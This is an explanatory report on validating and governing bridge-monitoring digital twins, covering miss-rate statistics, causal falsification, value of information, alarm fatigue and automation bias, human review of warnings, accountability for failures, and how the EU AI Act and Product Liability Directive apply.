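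### How many trials without a miss are enough

Dangerous states are so rare on bridges that owners can hardly measure how often a twin misses them. Suppose it misses each one with probability p. The probability that it detects n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a miss, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same arithmetic gave the figure of 300 closures for the Maeslant barrier.

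| Claimed miss rate | Trials needed without a miss | Time needed at one dangerous event a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | About 30 | 30 years |
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | 300 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 3,000 years |

A single miss raises the number for the middle row from about 300 to about 470. The rule also assumes the trials are independent and the miss rate stays the same. An update can change the miss rate, so strictly speaking the count restarts with each new version unless the owner can show that the update made no relevant difference.

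Years without a collapse are much weaker evidence than successful detections. Suppose ordinary bridges collapse once in 10,000 bridge-years, and an authority monitors 300 of them for ten years. Even if the monitoring were useless, the authority would expect only 0.3 collapses and have about a 74% chance of seeing none. To show with 95% confidence that the monitored bridges collapse less often than ordinary ones, it would need 30,000 bridge-years without a collapse, which would take a century with these 300 bridges.

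Pooling evidence can shorten the wait. Kamariotis and colleagues recommend monitoring a larger portfolio of structures and describe methods for sharing information between sufficiently similar ones. Pooling can mislead, though, if the twin works well on most designs and badly on one.

Engineers can also test smaller events that they produce on purpose, since they cannot stage 300 near-collapses. For example, crews can cut 300 wires in girders salvaged from demolished bridges to measure how well an acoustic system detects wire breaks. A separate structural calculation would have to establish how many breaks the bridge can tolerate.

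A third option is to rely on several safeguards. If the twin and a fixed strain limit each miss one dangerous state in ten, independently of each other, both miss only one in a hundred. The owner could then test each safeguard for a miss rate of 1 in 10, which takes about 30 trials each instead of 300. But independence is a strong assumption, because both safeguards could miss broken wires that barely change the strain.

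### What would have happened without the warning

Suppose a twin warns that a bridge is in danger, the owner closes and repairs it, and it does not collapse. Either the warning was false or the response worked, and the record looks the same either way. If the owner counted every closed bridge that remained standing as a false alarm, even a perfect twin would appear unreliable.

A bridge has one outcome if it stays open and another if it closes, but only one of them ever happens. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the outcome that does not happen is called the counterfactual. Comparing bridges that stayed open with bridges that were closed does not solve the problem, because engineers decide which to close for reasons that can also affect the outcome.

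In a hypothetical network of 100 bridges, half have hidden corrosion, and restricting a bridge to lighter vehicles halves its yearly loss of strength.

| | Loss if unrestricted | Loss if restricted | Bridges restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 corroded bridges | 4% | 2% | 40 |
| 50 sound bridges | 1% | 0.5% | 10 |

Restrictions halve deterioration on every bridge, but the engineers restricted mostly corroded bridges because they saw rust stains, which the database doesn't record. In the data, the restricted bridges therefore lose an average of 1.7% a year and the unrestricted ones 1.6%. A twin trained on these data could match held-out records almost perfectly and still wrongly predict that restrictions make deterioration slightly worse.

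In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) define a twin as correct if, for every possible course of action, the futures it simulates have the same probability distribution as the futures that would really follow. They show that records of past operation can reveal that a twin is wrong, but cannot certify that it is correct without strong assumptions, for example that no unrecorded factor, such as the rust stains, influenced both the action and the outcome.

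Their method extends bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. In the simplest case, the share of bridges that would crack if all of them stayed open lies between two values:

P(open and cracked) ≤ P(cracked if all stay open) ≤ P(open and cracked) + P(closed).

Suppose 100 bridges trigger the same warning. The owner closes 20 and leaves 80 open, and four of the open bridges develop a serious crack within a year. Had all 100 stayed open, between 4 and 24 would have cracked, because anywhere from none to all of the 20 closed bridges might have cracked. The data would contradict a predicted crack rate of 40%, provided that the gap between 40% and 24% is too large to be chance, but they would neither confirm nor refute a prediction of 15%.

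When people follow a twin more consistently, its record provides less evidence about whether they were right to do so. For example, if the owner closes every bridge after a warning, the bounds run from 0 to 100%, and the data cannot refute any prediction about what would have happened if the bridges had stayed open.

Cornish and colleagues applied their method to a simulator of human physiology, using hospital records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. The method requires a dataset of independent cases from the same process. Hospitals can collect such a dataset far more easily than road authorities, whose bridges differ in design, age and traffic.

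Some questions would remain unanswerable even with ideal data. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) proposes testing a twin's causal credibility in layers. According to the framework, no test can ever show how the outcomes under two different actions are related in the same individual. Suppose experiments showed that 30 of 100 bridges fail without a repair and 10 of 100 fail with it. These totals would fit either a repair that saved 20 bridges and harmed none, or one that saved 30 and caused 10 others to fail.

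*A digital twin should make a risky claim* (De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues, *Nature Physics*, 2026) argues that a twin should be a model that people can update, test against intervention and show to be wrong, not just a digital replica. Ordinary bridge work offers many chances to run such tests, because crews already replace road surfaces, close lanes and, as at KW51, strengthen connections. Before strengthening work, a twin's developers could publish the shift they expect in each natural frequency, with a margin narrow enough that the result could prove them wrong. Success would support the twin's predictions about strengthening, but would be little evidence that it can predict what happens if a failing bridge stays open.

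Engineers can't keep a suspect bridge in service to test a prediction that it will collapse. After closing it, though, they can open up the concrete and check whether the reported damage exists. This tests the diagnosis behind the warning, but not whether the bridge would have collapsed.

The owner also needs to check bridges that triggered no warning, because if inspectors follow up only the warnings, the statistics will omit any damage the twin missed. The owner can order extra inspections of a random sample of these bridges, thorough enough to find hidden damage. If 300 such inspections find no serious damage, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the twin's all-clear results miss serious damage.

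## What engineers and managers do with a twin's warnings

A digital twin that passes every test still benefits nobody if its output never changes a decision. Decision theorists measure this benefit as the value of information, the expected outcome with the information minus the expected outcome without it:

VoI = E[ max over actions a of u(a, y) ] − max over actions a of u(a).

Here y is the reading and u is the expected utility of an action, which can be the negative of its expected cost. In the first term, the manager sees the reading before she chooses, and E averages over all the readings she might get. In the second term, she chooses without a reading. For repeated decisions, *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (2021) compares expected long-term costs in the same way, with later costs discounted.

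Suppose a lorry has hit a bridge and there is a 20% chance of serious damage. Closing the bridge costs 100,000 euros, and keeping it open costs 1 million if it is damaged. Without a sensor, the manager closes the bridge, because keeping it open would cost 200,000 euros on average. Now suppose the manager has a sensor that raises an alarm on 90% of damaged bridges and 10% of undamaged ones.

| Result | Probability of this result | Probability of damage | Best action | Expected cost |
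|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 26% | 69% | Close | 100,000 euros |
| No alarm | 74% | 2.7% | Stay open | 27,000 euros |

The average cost falls to 46,000 euros, so the sensor is worth 54,000. A manager who closes the bridge after every collision, whatever the reading, still pays 100,000 and gains nothing from the sensor.

A manager can have good reason to make the same decision whether or not the sensor raises an alarm. If a failure cost 5 million euros, a 2.7% chance of damage would mean an expected loss of 135,000 euros, and she would be right to close the bridge even without an alarm. The sensor would then have no value for this decision, although its accuracy would be unchanged. Li and Pozzi, in *Parametric Analysis of Value of Information for Monitoring Infrastructure Components*, add that a sensor is useful only if the manager can process the information and react in time, and if it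 detects something she could not have predicted without it.

Regulations can also remove the value of monitoring. If they require an inspection every two or three years regardless of the readings, monitoring cannot save the cost of those inspections. Kamariotis and colleagues regard this rule-based culture as an obstacle to monitoring and say that regulators would have to take monitoring into account when writing new guidelines.

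### Prior beliefs and the Streicker Bridge

*Value of information* (Zonta, Glisic and Adriaenssens, 2014) describes bridge managers as often deciding from experience or common sense and sometimes disregarding what monitoring suggests. They weigh the results against what they already believe about the bridge and how far they trust the system. The paper gives this description of practice as the reason for its model, but does not measure how often it happens.

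Their example is the Streicker Bridge, a footbridge over a busy road at Princeton University with fibre-optic strain sensors. The bridge and sensors are real, but the manager and the accident are invented. *Quantifying the benefit of SHM* (Bolognani, Verzobio and colleagues, 2018) uses the same example and gives the figures. A truck hits the arch that supports the deck, and the manager believes there is a 30% chance of major damage. If the bridge is undamaged, he expects the strain at midspan to change by about 0, give or take 300 microstrain (millionths of the original length). If it is damaged, he expects a change of about 1,000, give or take 600. Closing the bridge and the road for a month costs $139,800, and a failure costs $881,600.

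A manager who minimises expected cost should close the bridge when the probability of damage exceeds 139,800/881,600, or about 16%. For a manager whose prior probability of damage is 30%, this threshold corresponds to a reading of 310 microstrain. Under the same assumptions, managers with other priors would close the bridge at very different readings.

| Belief in damage before the reading | Belief after a reading of 500 microstrain | Closes the bridge |
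|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | Above about 810 microstrain |
| 30% | 38% | Above 310 microstrain |
| 75% | 81% | Whatever the reading |

At a reading of 500 microstrain, one manager would therefore keep the bridge open and another would close it, although both apply Bayes' theorem correctly. If a manager's prior belief is above about 71%, no reading from this sensor would justify keeping the bridge open. A strong prior belief is reasonable if it rests on a recent inspection, but the calculation gives it just as much weight when it rests on the bridge never having caused trouble.

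The assumed cost of failure matters as much as the manager's prior belief. The assumed $881,600 is less than the value American transport officials use for a single death, which is more than $10 million. If a failure cost more than about $4.3 million, a manager with a 30% prior belief would close the bridge whatever the reading, and the sensor would have no value for this decision.

Managers also have to judge whether a strange reading comes from the bridge or the instrument. Cappello, Zonta and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of prior perception on bridge health diagnosis*, studied this problem on the Adige Bridge in Italy, whose deck hangs from 12 cables. After a year of monitoring, the data seemed to show the cables getting shorter, contrary to expectation. During that year, technicians had serviced the unit that reads the sensors. The researchers modelled four engineers with different levels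 of trust in the instruments and knowledge of the structure, and showed how these differences changed their conclusions. The wrong level of trust can lead an engineer to dismiss a real change or to mistake a maintenance fault for movement in the bridge.

Real managers may not follow Bayes' theorem. *Consequences of Representativeness Bias on SHM-Based Decision-Making* (Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) modelled managers who judge by resemblance, so a bridge in poor condition seems unsafe to them because it looks like an unsafe bridge. All three of the paper's models predicted that the manager would wrongly judge a bridge unsafe from its condition rating. A twin that displays a red "condition" score could encourage this mistake if it doesn't also show the bridge's remaining strength.

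The uncertainty of a result matters too. Zorzi et al. (2025), in *Test accuracy requirements for optimal decision-making in management of post-tensioned concrete bridges*, warn against closing a safe bridge because of a highly uncertain test result. Foden and Zuker (2025) say the engineers who run a monitoring system are responsible for explaining each sensor type's limits to everyone who receives the data.

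### How monitoring can have negative value

Free information can never have negative value for a single rational decision-maker, because she can always ignore it. This no longer holds when one person pays for the monitoring and another acts on it. Bolognani and colleagues imagine an owner, Ophelia, who decides whether to install the sensors, and a manager, Malcolm, who decides whether to close the bridge. They have the same beliefs and interpret the readings the same way, but Ophelia minimises expected cost, while Malcolm gives large losses either more or less weight than she does.

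| Prior belief in damage | Malcolm's attitude to risk | Value if Ophelia made every decision | Value to Ophelia when Malcolm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Cautious | $55,200 | About $51,000 |
| 10% | Cautious | $53,200 | $103,700 |
| 55% | Risk-seeking | About $12,500 | −$10,600 |

With a 30% prior belief, Malcolm and Ophelia would both close the bridge if they had no sensor. With a sensor, Malcolm closes it above 170 microstrain, but Ophelia would wait until 310, so she loses a little from closures she considers needless.

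With a 10% prior belief and no sensor, Malcolm would close the bridge and Ophelia would keep it open. Malcolm makes the decisions, and the sensor often reassures him enough to leave the bridge open. This makes the sensor worth almost twice as much to Ophelia as it would be if she made the decisions herself.

The sensor has negative value for Ophelia when damage is more likely than not and Malcolm is willing to gamble. Without a sensor, both would close the bridge. With one, Malcolm would keep it open at any reading up to 423 microstrain, whereas Ophelia would close it above 70. By these figures, he would keep it open about half the time, which saves an average of about $71,000 in closure costs but adds about $81,500 in expected losses from failure. Ophelia would pay up to $10,600 to keep him from seeing the readings.

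Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring*, worked out when monitoring can have negative value in decisions with two states and two actions. If the manager and the owner would both close the bridge without monitoring, the value can be negative only if the manager is more willing to take risks than the owner, and a small difference is not enough. In their simplest case, the manager's trigger level has to be more than twice the owner's.

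How common this is on real bridges is unknown, because the managers in these studies are fictional and the researchers chose their attitudes to risk. Bolognani and colleagues expect a manager responsible for one bridge to be more cautious than an owner of many, which would rule out a negative value of this kind. But a manager whose superiors judge him mainly on congestion could well be less cautious than the owner, and might use reassuring readings to keep open a suspect bridge he would otherwise have closed. Conditional operation creates the same opportunity.

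Verzobio and colleagues suggest that the owner could bind the manager to her preferences with a written procedure, but they also list binding rules as a separate cause of negative value. If the chance of damage in the earlier lorry example is reduced to 1%, staying open costs 10,000 euros on average. After an alarm the chance of damage is still only about 8%, so staying open remains cheaper than closing. A rule that requires closure after every alarm raises the average cost to 11,800 euros, and an owner who thinks only of cost would rather not have the sensor. The rule may still be right, even though it discourages her from looking for damage, if the people on the bridge would bear losses that her figures leave out.

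### Visible damage and three different responses

The managers in these models respond to a single number, but in three well-documented cases involving American bridges, engineers had to interpret damage that people had already seen. None of the bridges had a digital twin that advised on closure.

A footbridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto a road on 15 March 2018, killing six people. Cracks near one end of the span had been growing. At a meeting on the morning of the collapse, the design firm told the builder, the university and the state transportation department that the cracks were not a safety concern. The bridge fell while a crew was tightening steel rods in the cracked member, with traffic still passing underneath.

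In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, attributed the collapse to the design firm's calculation errors. An outside firm had reviewed the design and missed them. The NTSB also found that the designer had not obtained an independent review of the plan to tighten the rods, and criticised all the organisations involved for failing to stop the work and close the road. The firm whose error had caused the cracks helped judge how serious they were, and the others accepted its judgment. More sensors would probably have helped little if the same firm had interpreted the readings.

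The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed on 28 January 2022 with a bus and several cars on it, but nobody died. For years, inspectors had reported corrosion in its steel legs and recommended maintenance and repairs. In its 2024 report, the NTSB attributed the collapse to the city's failure to act on those recommendations.

The bridge's posted limit of 26 tons also contributed, because it was based on a load rating that assumed too little asphalt on the deck and too much strength in the corroded legs. The NTSB concluded that a correct calculation would have required the city to close the bridge. The inspectors had called for work that the city could postpone, and the incorrect rating appeared to show that traffic could continue in the meantime. A twin that reports "capacity above legal load" could have the same effect, because a manager would find it hard to weigh a list of rusty parts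 against a precise number.

Inspectors found cracks in the concrete girders of the West Seattle Bridge in 2013, and the Seattle Department of Transportation began monitoring them in 2014. On 23 March 2020, an inspection showed that the cracks were growing rapidly, and the department closed the bridge that day, although it was one of the city's busiest. It reopened in September 2022 after repairs.

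The measurements in Seattle had two advantages over the evidence in Pittsburgh. Engineers could compare each crack with its earlier size and see that the damage was accelerating, and the department that received the result could close the bridge itself. In Miami, several organisations shared responsibility, and each could wait for another to act. But three cases cannot show which difference mattered most, and nobody can know whether the West Seattle Bridge would have fallen. The department had known about the cracks for more than six years and acted quickly only once they were growing rapidly.

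### Ignored alarms and unchecked advice

Studies of how people respond to alarms and automated advice come mainly from aviation, industrial plants and hospitals. Similar studies of bridge engineers are hard to find, so the results below are only a guide to how people might respond to a twin's warnings.

The closest infrastructure case is the rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010. The operator, Enbridge, had software that compared the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, much as a twin compares predictions with measurements. The software raised leak alarms, but control-room staff attributed them to gaps in the column of oil, a familiar and harmless cause, and restarted the line twice. According to the NTSB's 2012 report, the leak continued for more than 17 hours, and 81% of the spilled oil escaped during the restarts. Staff did not follow a company rule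 that required them to shut the line down if they could not resolve such a problem within ten minutes. A bridge engineer who knows that frost causes most alarms could dismiss a real one in the same way.

People also miss alarms when there are too many. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, according to the British Health and Safety Executive. A widely used guideline from EEMUA, an association of industrial plant operators, sets the acceptable average for a control-room operator at less than one alarm every ten minutes. The detector that Yan tested at KW51 would produce about 96 false alarms a day, or one every 15 minutes. An operator watching one such bridge would be within the guideline, but an operator watching ten would get a false alarm about every 90 seconds.

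In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. If bridge operators did the same with alarms that are genuine 1% of the time, they would ignore almost all of them, even though closing a badly deteriorated bridge after every such alarm can still be right according to the earlier cost calculation.

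A field study of air traffic control, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), found a less worrying pattern in 495 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. About 45% were false, but the study found no evidence that controllers in centres with more false alerts ignored genuine ones or responded to them later. Controllers were watching the traffic themselves and had often redirected an aircraft before the alert appeared, so they did not depend on the alert to discover the problem. An engineer cannot watch wires corrode inside a duct, so she depends more on the alarm than the controllers did.

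The opposite error is to trust automation too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid. The gauges were always correct, but the aid was not. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Experienced engineers might do better than students, but the experiment shows that people do not always use the independent evidence available to them.

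These results suggest that people learn to ignore a twin that often gives false alarms, and to stop checking when a twin has performed well for a long time. A twin that rarely raises an alarm could cause both errors if people assume the structure is safe whenever there is no alarm and have no practice in responding to one.

### A framework with a simulated person

Human-in-the-loop designs are meant to avoid these errors by giving people a defined role in the software's reasoning. Writing in *Applied Sciences* in February 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues propose one such design, which combines human experience, AI and engineering knowledge. Their article is called *Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Modeling for Smart Civil Infrastructure Operation and Maintenance*.

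People contribute in three ways. Inspectors label and annotate what they find, including details that cameras miss, such as unusual sounds. Teams of inspectors, analysts and managers record their agreed view of the bridge and the reasons for it. Experienced engineers supply priorities and decision rules, for example which cracks need immediate repair and which can wait.

In the case study, a concrete bridge deck is cracking:

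1. The AI compares crack widths and lengths over time and flags possible anomalies. These are not yet diagnoses.
2. A person interprets each anomaly and rejects those caused by noise or the surroundings.
3. The software checks the combined result against design codes, known causes of damage and past cases. If it finds a conflict, it revises the diagnosis.
4. The twin recommends further monitoring, a local repair or strengthening, and keeps a record of the reasoning.

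The record lets an engineer see which step led to a recommendation. But the published algorithm merges the person's judgment with the AI's signals before it checks for conflicts, and it checks only the merged result against the stored knowledge. If an inspector thinks a crack is harmless and the AI rates it as dangerous, no step reports the disagreement. The algorithm also doesn't specify who prevails when the merged result contradicts the codes. Sun and colleagues intend the algorithm to show the framework's logic and leave such details to the implementation, but these details determine whether the person can overrule the software or only supplies one of its inputs.

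Sun and colleagues tested the framework on synthetic crack data and simulated the human judgment with rules from inspection standards, such as classes of crack width. They compared the framework qualitatively with an AI-only twin and concluded that it explains its diagnoses and controls false alarms better. They say they were testing whether the framework is coherent and workable, and they leave measurements of its performance to future work.

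The case study provides no evidence about over-reliance or alarm fatigue because its simulated inspector applies crack-width rules and does not defer to the software or start ignoring repeated alarms. To get such evidence, researchers could give working inspectors a mix of correct and incorrect AI results and compare their decisions with those of inspectors working without the AI.

### When human approval protects a bridge

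Owners often treat human approval as the main safeguard against a twin's errors. Approval can prevent those errors only if the reviewer sometimes refuses, and her refusals must be right often enough to justify the delay and the mistakes she adds.

The badly deteriorated bridge from the earlier cost example shows how demanding this is. After an alarm there, the chance of a collapse that day is about 0.94%. A collapse costs 100 million euros and a day's closure costs 50,000. If an engineer has to approve each closure and correctly rejects 90% of the false alarms, she saves an average of about 44,600 euros per alarm in needless closures. But if she also rejects more than about one in 21 genuine alarms, the expected collapse losses exceed that saving.

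The time an engineer takes to review a warning can do as much harm as her mistakes. If the danger is spread evenly over the day, an hour's review with traffic still on the bridge exposes people to about one in 24 of the collapses that an immediate closure would prevent. That exposure alone cancels most of the benefit of the review, even if her judgment is perfect.

Closing the bridge during the review changes the result.

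| | Badly deteriorated bridge | Sound bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from an hour open after an alarm | About 39,200 euros | About 40 euros |
| Cost of an hour's closure | About 2,100 euros | About 2,100 euros |
| Better order | Close, then review | Review, then close if necessary |

These figures assume that the cost of a closure is proportional to its duration, which understates the cost of a short closure at rush hour. The gap on the deteriorated bridge is wide enough that even a large error would not reverse the result. An owner can therefore decide in advance, for each bridge, whether to stop traffic while the engineer examines the alarm.

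An engineer needs enough time to reach her own judgment about each alarm. If checking an alarm takes 40 minutes and she receives three an hour, she will have to approve or reject half of them without checking. The owner then has to reduce the number of alarms or employ more reviewers.

The reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the twin. A second chart based on the same faulty strain gauge will repeat the error, but a camera, a different type of sensor, a hand calculation or an inspector on site could reveal it. In Miami, the designer's reassurance needed such an independent check. The experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggests that the owner should require the reviewer to examine this evidence and record a judgment before seeing the twin's recommendation.

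Finally, the engineer needs the power to refuse the twin's recommendations. Even with formal authority to do so, she may hesitate if her superiors will blame her for the resulting traffic jam or demand a written justification only when she disagrees with the software. Requiring reasons for approvals as well as refusals would remove part of that pressure. She also needs the authority to close a bridge when the twin reports no problem.

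Without these conditions, requiring human approval delays the twin's decisions but leaves it with the same effective authority. The delay does little harm when the twin recommends a repair for next year, but it can be dangerous when prestressing steel is failing, and it would defeat the purpose of earthquake braking.

An owner can test whether the engineers who review a twin's warnings catch its mistakes. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A road authority could likewise send its engineers recorded or simulated alarms, some genuine and some false, through a channel that cannot operate the traffic lights. The test should include cases in which the twin reports a damaged bridge as sound, because engineers who review only alarms get no practice at finding damage the twin has missed.

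## Who is accountable when a twin's output is wrong

Suppose a bridge with old prestressing steel may stay open only while acoustic sensors monitor it for breaking wires. Every morning its digital twin shows "capacity above legal load", and the responsible engineer approves another day of traffic. One afternoon the bridge collapses, killing three people in a car.

An inquiry finds that corrosion only partly explains the collapse. After a year without alarms, the owner had cut close-range inspections from every two weeks to every three months. Three weeks before the collapse, a power fault had disabled half the sensors. The latest version of the model treated missing acoustic data as time in which no wire broke, and the display did not show that data was missing.

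| Party | Controlled | Knew | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether the bridge stayed open, and how often inspectors went | That the steel was suspect and inspections had become rarer | A safe road, and a check that the monitoring worked |
| Responsible engineer | The daily approval | What the display showed | The care of a competent engineer, including asking what the display leaves out |
| Twin's supplier | The display, instructions and sales claims | How the model handled gaps, from the developer's release notes | A product safe for its advertised use, with its limits stated |
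| Model's developer | How the model handled gaps | That it counted them as silence, but not that a bridge's opening depended on it | Proper testing, and notice of known weaknesses |
| Sensor contractor | Power, repairs and fault reports | That half the sensors were dead | Repair and notice as fast as the contract required |

The contractor knew only that the sensors were dead, the supplier and developer knew only what the model would do with dead sensors, and the engineer, who could have stopped the traffic, knew neither.

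Ignorance is not a complete defence, because courts also ask what a careful person would have found out. A well-known American test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand treated an omitted precaution as negligent if

B < P L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. The badly deteriorated bridge from the earlier cost example had a daily collapse risk of 1 in 10,000, or about 0.21% over three weeks. If a special inspection would have prevented half of that risk, it was worth about 105,000 euros, far more than it costs. On the sound bridge, with a risk of 1 in 10 million a day, the same inspection was worth about 105 euros. Leaving dead sensors unattended for three weeks could therefore be negligent on one bridge and excusable on the other. Few courts do this arithmetic openly,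 and the probabilities would be in dispute.

The inquiry also has to ask what would have happened if the display had been right. If the engineer would have kept the bridge open during the repair anyway, the missing warning did not cause the deaths, although her decision might have. On these facts, the owner seems most likely to be held accountable. It made safety depend on the sensors, set no rule for closing the bridge when they failed, and reduced the inspections that might have found the damage.

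### Named roles in the American rules

In the United States, the federal *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (eCFR, 2024) make each state's transportation department responsible for inspecting highway bridges in the state, except those owned by federal agencies or tribal governments.

| Task | Who answers for it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection programme | Program manager | Set qualifications and training |
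| Routine inspection | Team leader | Take part at the bridge throughout |
| Load rating | Registered professional engineer | Finish within three months of a change that calls for a new rating |
| Load posting | State department | Put up signs within 30 days of a rating that requires them |
| Closure | State department | Close at once when the bridge meets the state's written criteria, and always below a capacity of 3 tons |

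A state may delegate many of these functions by written agreement, but it remains responsible for them. The 2022 revision (Federal Register, 2022) also requires inspection organisations to keep a registry of nationally certified inspectors, which makes it easy to check later whether a certified inspector was present.

Under the rules, an engineer could use a twin for a load rating, which the eCFR defines as an analysis based on the bridge plans and supplemented by measurements and other information from an inspection. But "capacity above legal load" would then be her rating, and she would have to be able to defend it. A year without sensor alerts could not replace the team leader's visit. Named roles do not guarantee correct work, as the wrong load rating in Pittsburgh showed, but they prevent an owner from arguing that the decision belonged to the software.

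### When EU law treats a bridge monitor as high-risk

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. For a bridge monitor, the classification depends on four questions.

The EU AI Act covers software only if it is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore probably not cover the fixed alarm conditions at the Elsenbrücke, but it would cover the learned classifier for the Stennertbrücke.

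To be high-risk, the system must also belong to a listed field. Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and flood defences are not listed, so a learned monitor on a railway bridge such as KW51 would not be high-risk under this heading. A program that closes lanes or sets weight limits on a road bridge fits "road traffic" well. One that only schedules repairs fits less well because it manages the structure rather than the traffic.

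Recital 55 describes "safety components" as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One of its examples is a system for monitoring water pressure, so a supplier cannot claim that its twin falls outside the category just because the twin only monitors.

Under conditional operation, a bridge can legally stay open only with sensors, although cars can physically cross without them. If "function" included legal permission, the bridges that depend most on monitoring would fall outside the category, so it makes more sense to read "function" as physical.

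In July 2026 the EU narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 3(14) still covers components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property, but a safety function must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). New paragraphs exclude systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

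These provisions support different conclusions about a twin sold as a maintenance planner. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) leaves the intended purpose to the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. A supplier could cite this recital and add that the corroded steel, not the software, endangers drivers. That argument is weak for the imaginary bridge, where a false "safe" kept traffic on a failing structure, but stronger where regular inspections continue and would probably catch the same damage. The danger of a twin's failure therefore depends partly on the owner's inspection practices, which the supplier may never see.

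The fourth question is whether Article 6(3) exempts the system. To be exempt, the system must pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. Under Recital 53, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

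| What the twin does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Sorts readings by sensor and date | Exempt as a procedural task, if it is a safety component at all |
| Checks an engineer's finished load rating for slips | Probably exempt |
| Ranks bridges for extra inspections while regular ones continue | Arguably exempt as preparation |
| Tells the person who decides on closure that capacity is sufficient | Probably high-risk |
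| Turns the traffic lights red | High-risk |

This comes close to making effective authority a legal test. A human signature does not secure the exemption if the output determines what the human signs. But the Act's test covers a system's influence before it enters service, based on its intended use, and effective authority can grow afterwards. A ranking tool that was exempt at purchase may later determine which bridges get inspected at all. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the new provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This is only a partial solution, because owners who slowly come to trust a tool may not notice that they have changed its purpose.

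The supplier first assesses whether its own system is high-risk and must document that assessment. The European Commission proposed that suppliers no longer have to register systems that rely on the exemption, but Parliament and the member states rejected the change, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. These help suppliers in borderline cases but do not bind courts.

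The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. From then on, providers must manage risks, test accuracy, build in logging and design for human oversight. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must follow its instructions and have competent people oversee it. None of these duties would apply yet if the imaginary bridge collapsed today.

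The rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market before that date until their design changes significantly. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the 2030 date was part of the transitional rule for older systems, so a road authority that buys a new twin in 2028 may not have until 2030 to comply.

### Who can claim compensation from the supplier

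For bereaved families, liability is likely to matter more than how the twin is classified. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly covers software, whether it runs on the owner's computer or in the cloud. National laws based on it apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

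Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss.

| Loss from the collapse | Covered by the directive |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A private car | Yes |
| A delivery van used only for work | No |
| The bridge itself, owned by a road authority | No |
| Hours lost on the diversion | No |

The owner would have to recover the cost of the bridge through its contract with the supplier or under other national law. Injured people can sue the owner as well as the supplier. The owner's fault does not reduce what the supplier owes them, though the supplier may later try to recover part of the money from the owner. A contract clause that calls the twin "for decision support only" does not limit the victims' claim either. The clause may affect how much safety people could expect from the product, but a sales brochure that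 promised continuous safety monitoring would also affect this.

Of the five parties, the supplier most clearly counts as a manufacturer. The developer can also be liable if the supplier integrated the developer's model into the twin. A contractor who only maintains sensors provides a service, and an engineer gives professional advice, so claims against them would normally rest on negligence or contract. An owner that substantially retrained the model might also count as a manufacturer, but this is uncertain for a public authority because the directive focuses on commercial activity.

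Recital 13 of the directive also says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. A supplier that installs software therefore faces a more obvious claim than a consulting firm that runs the same software itself and sends the owner a monthly opinion, even if both report the same wrong capacity.

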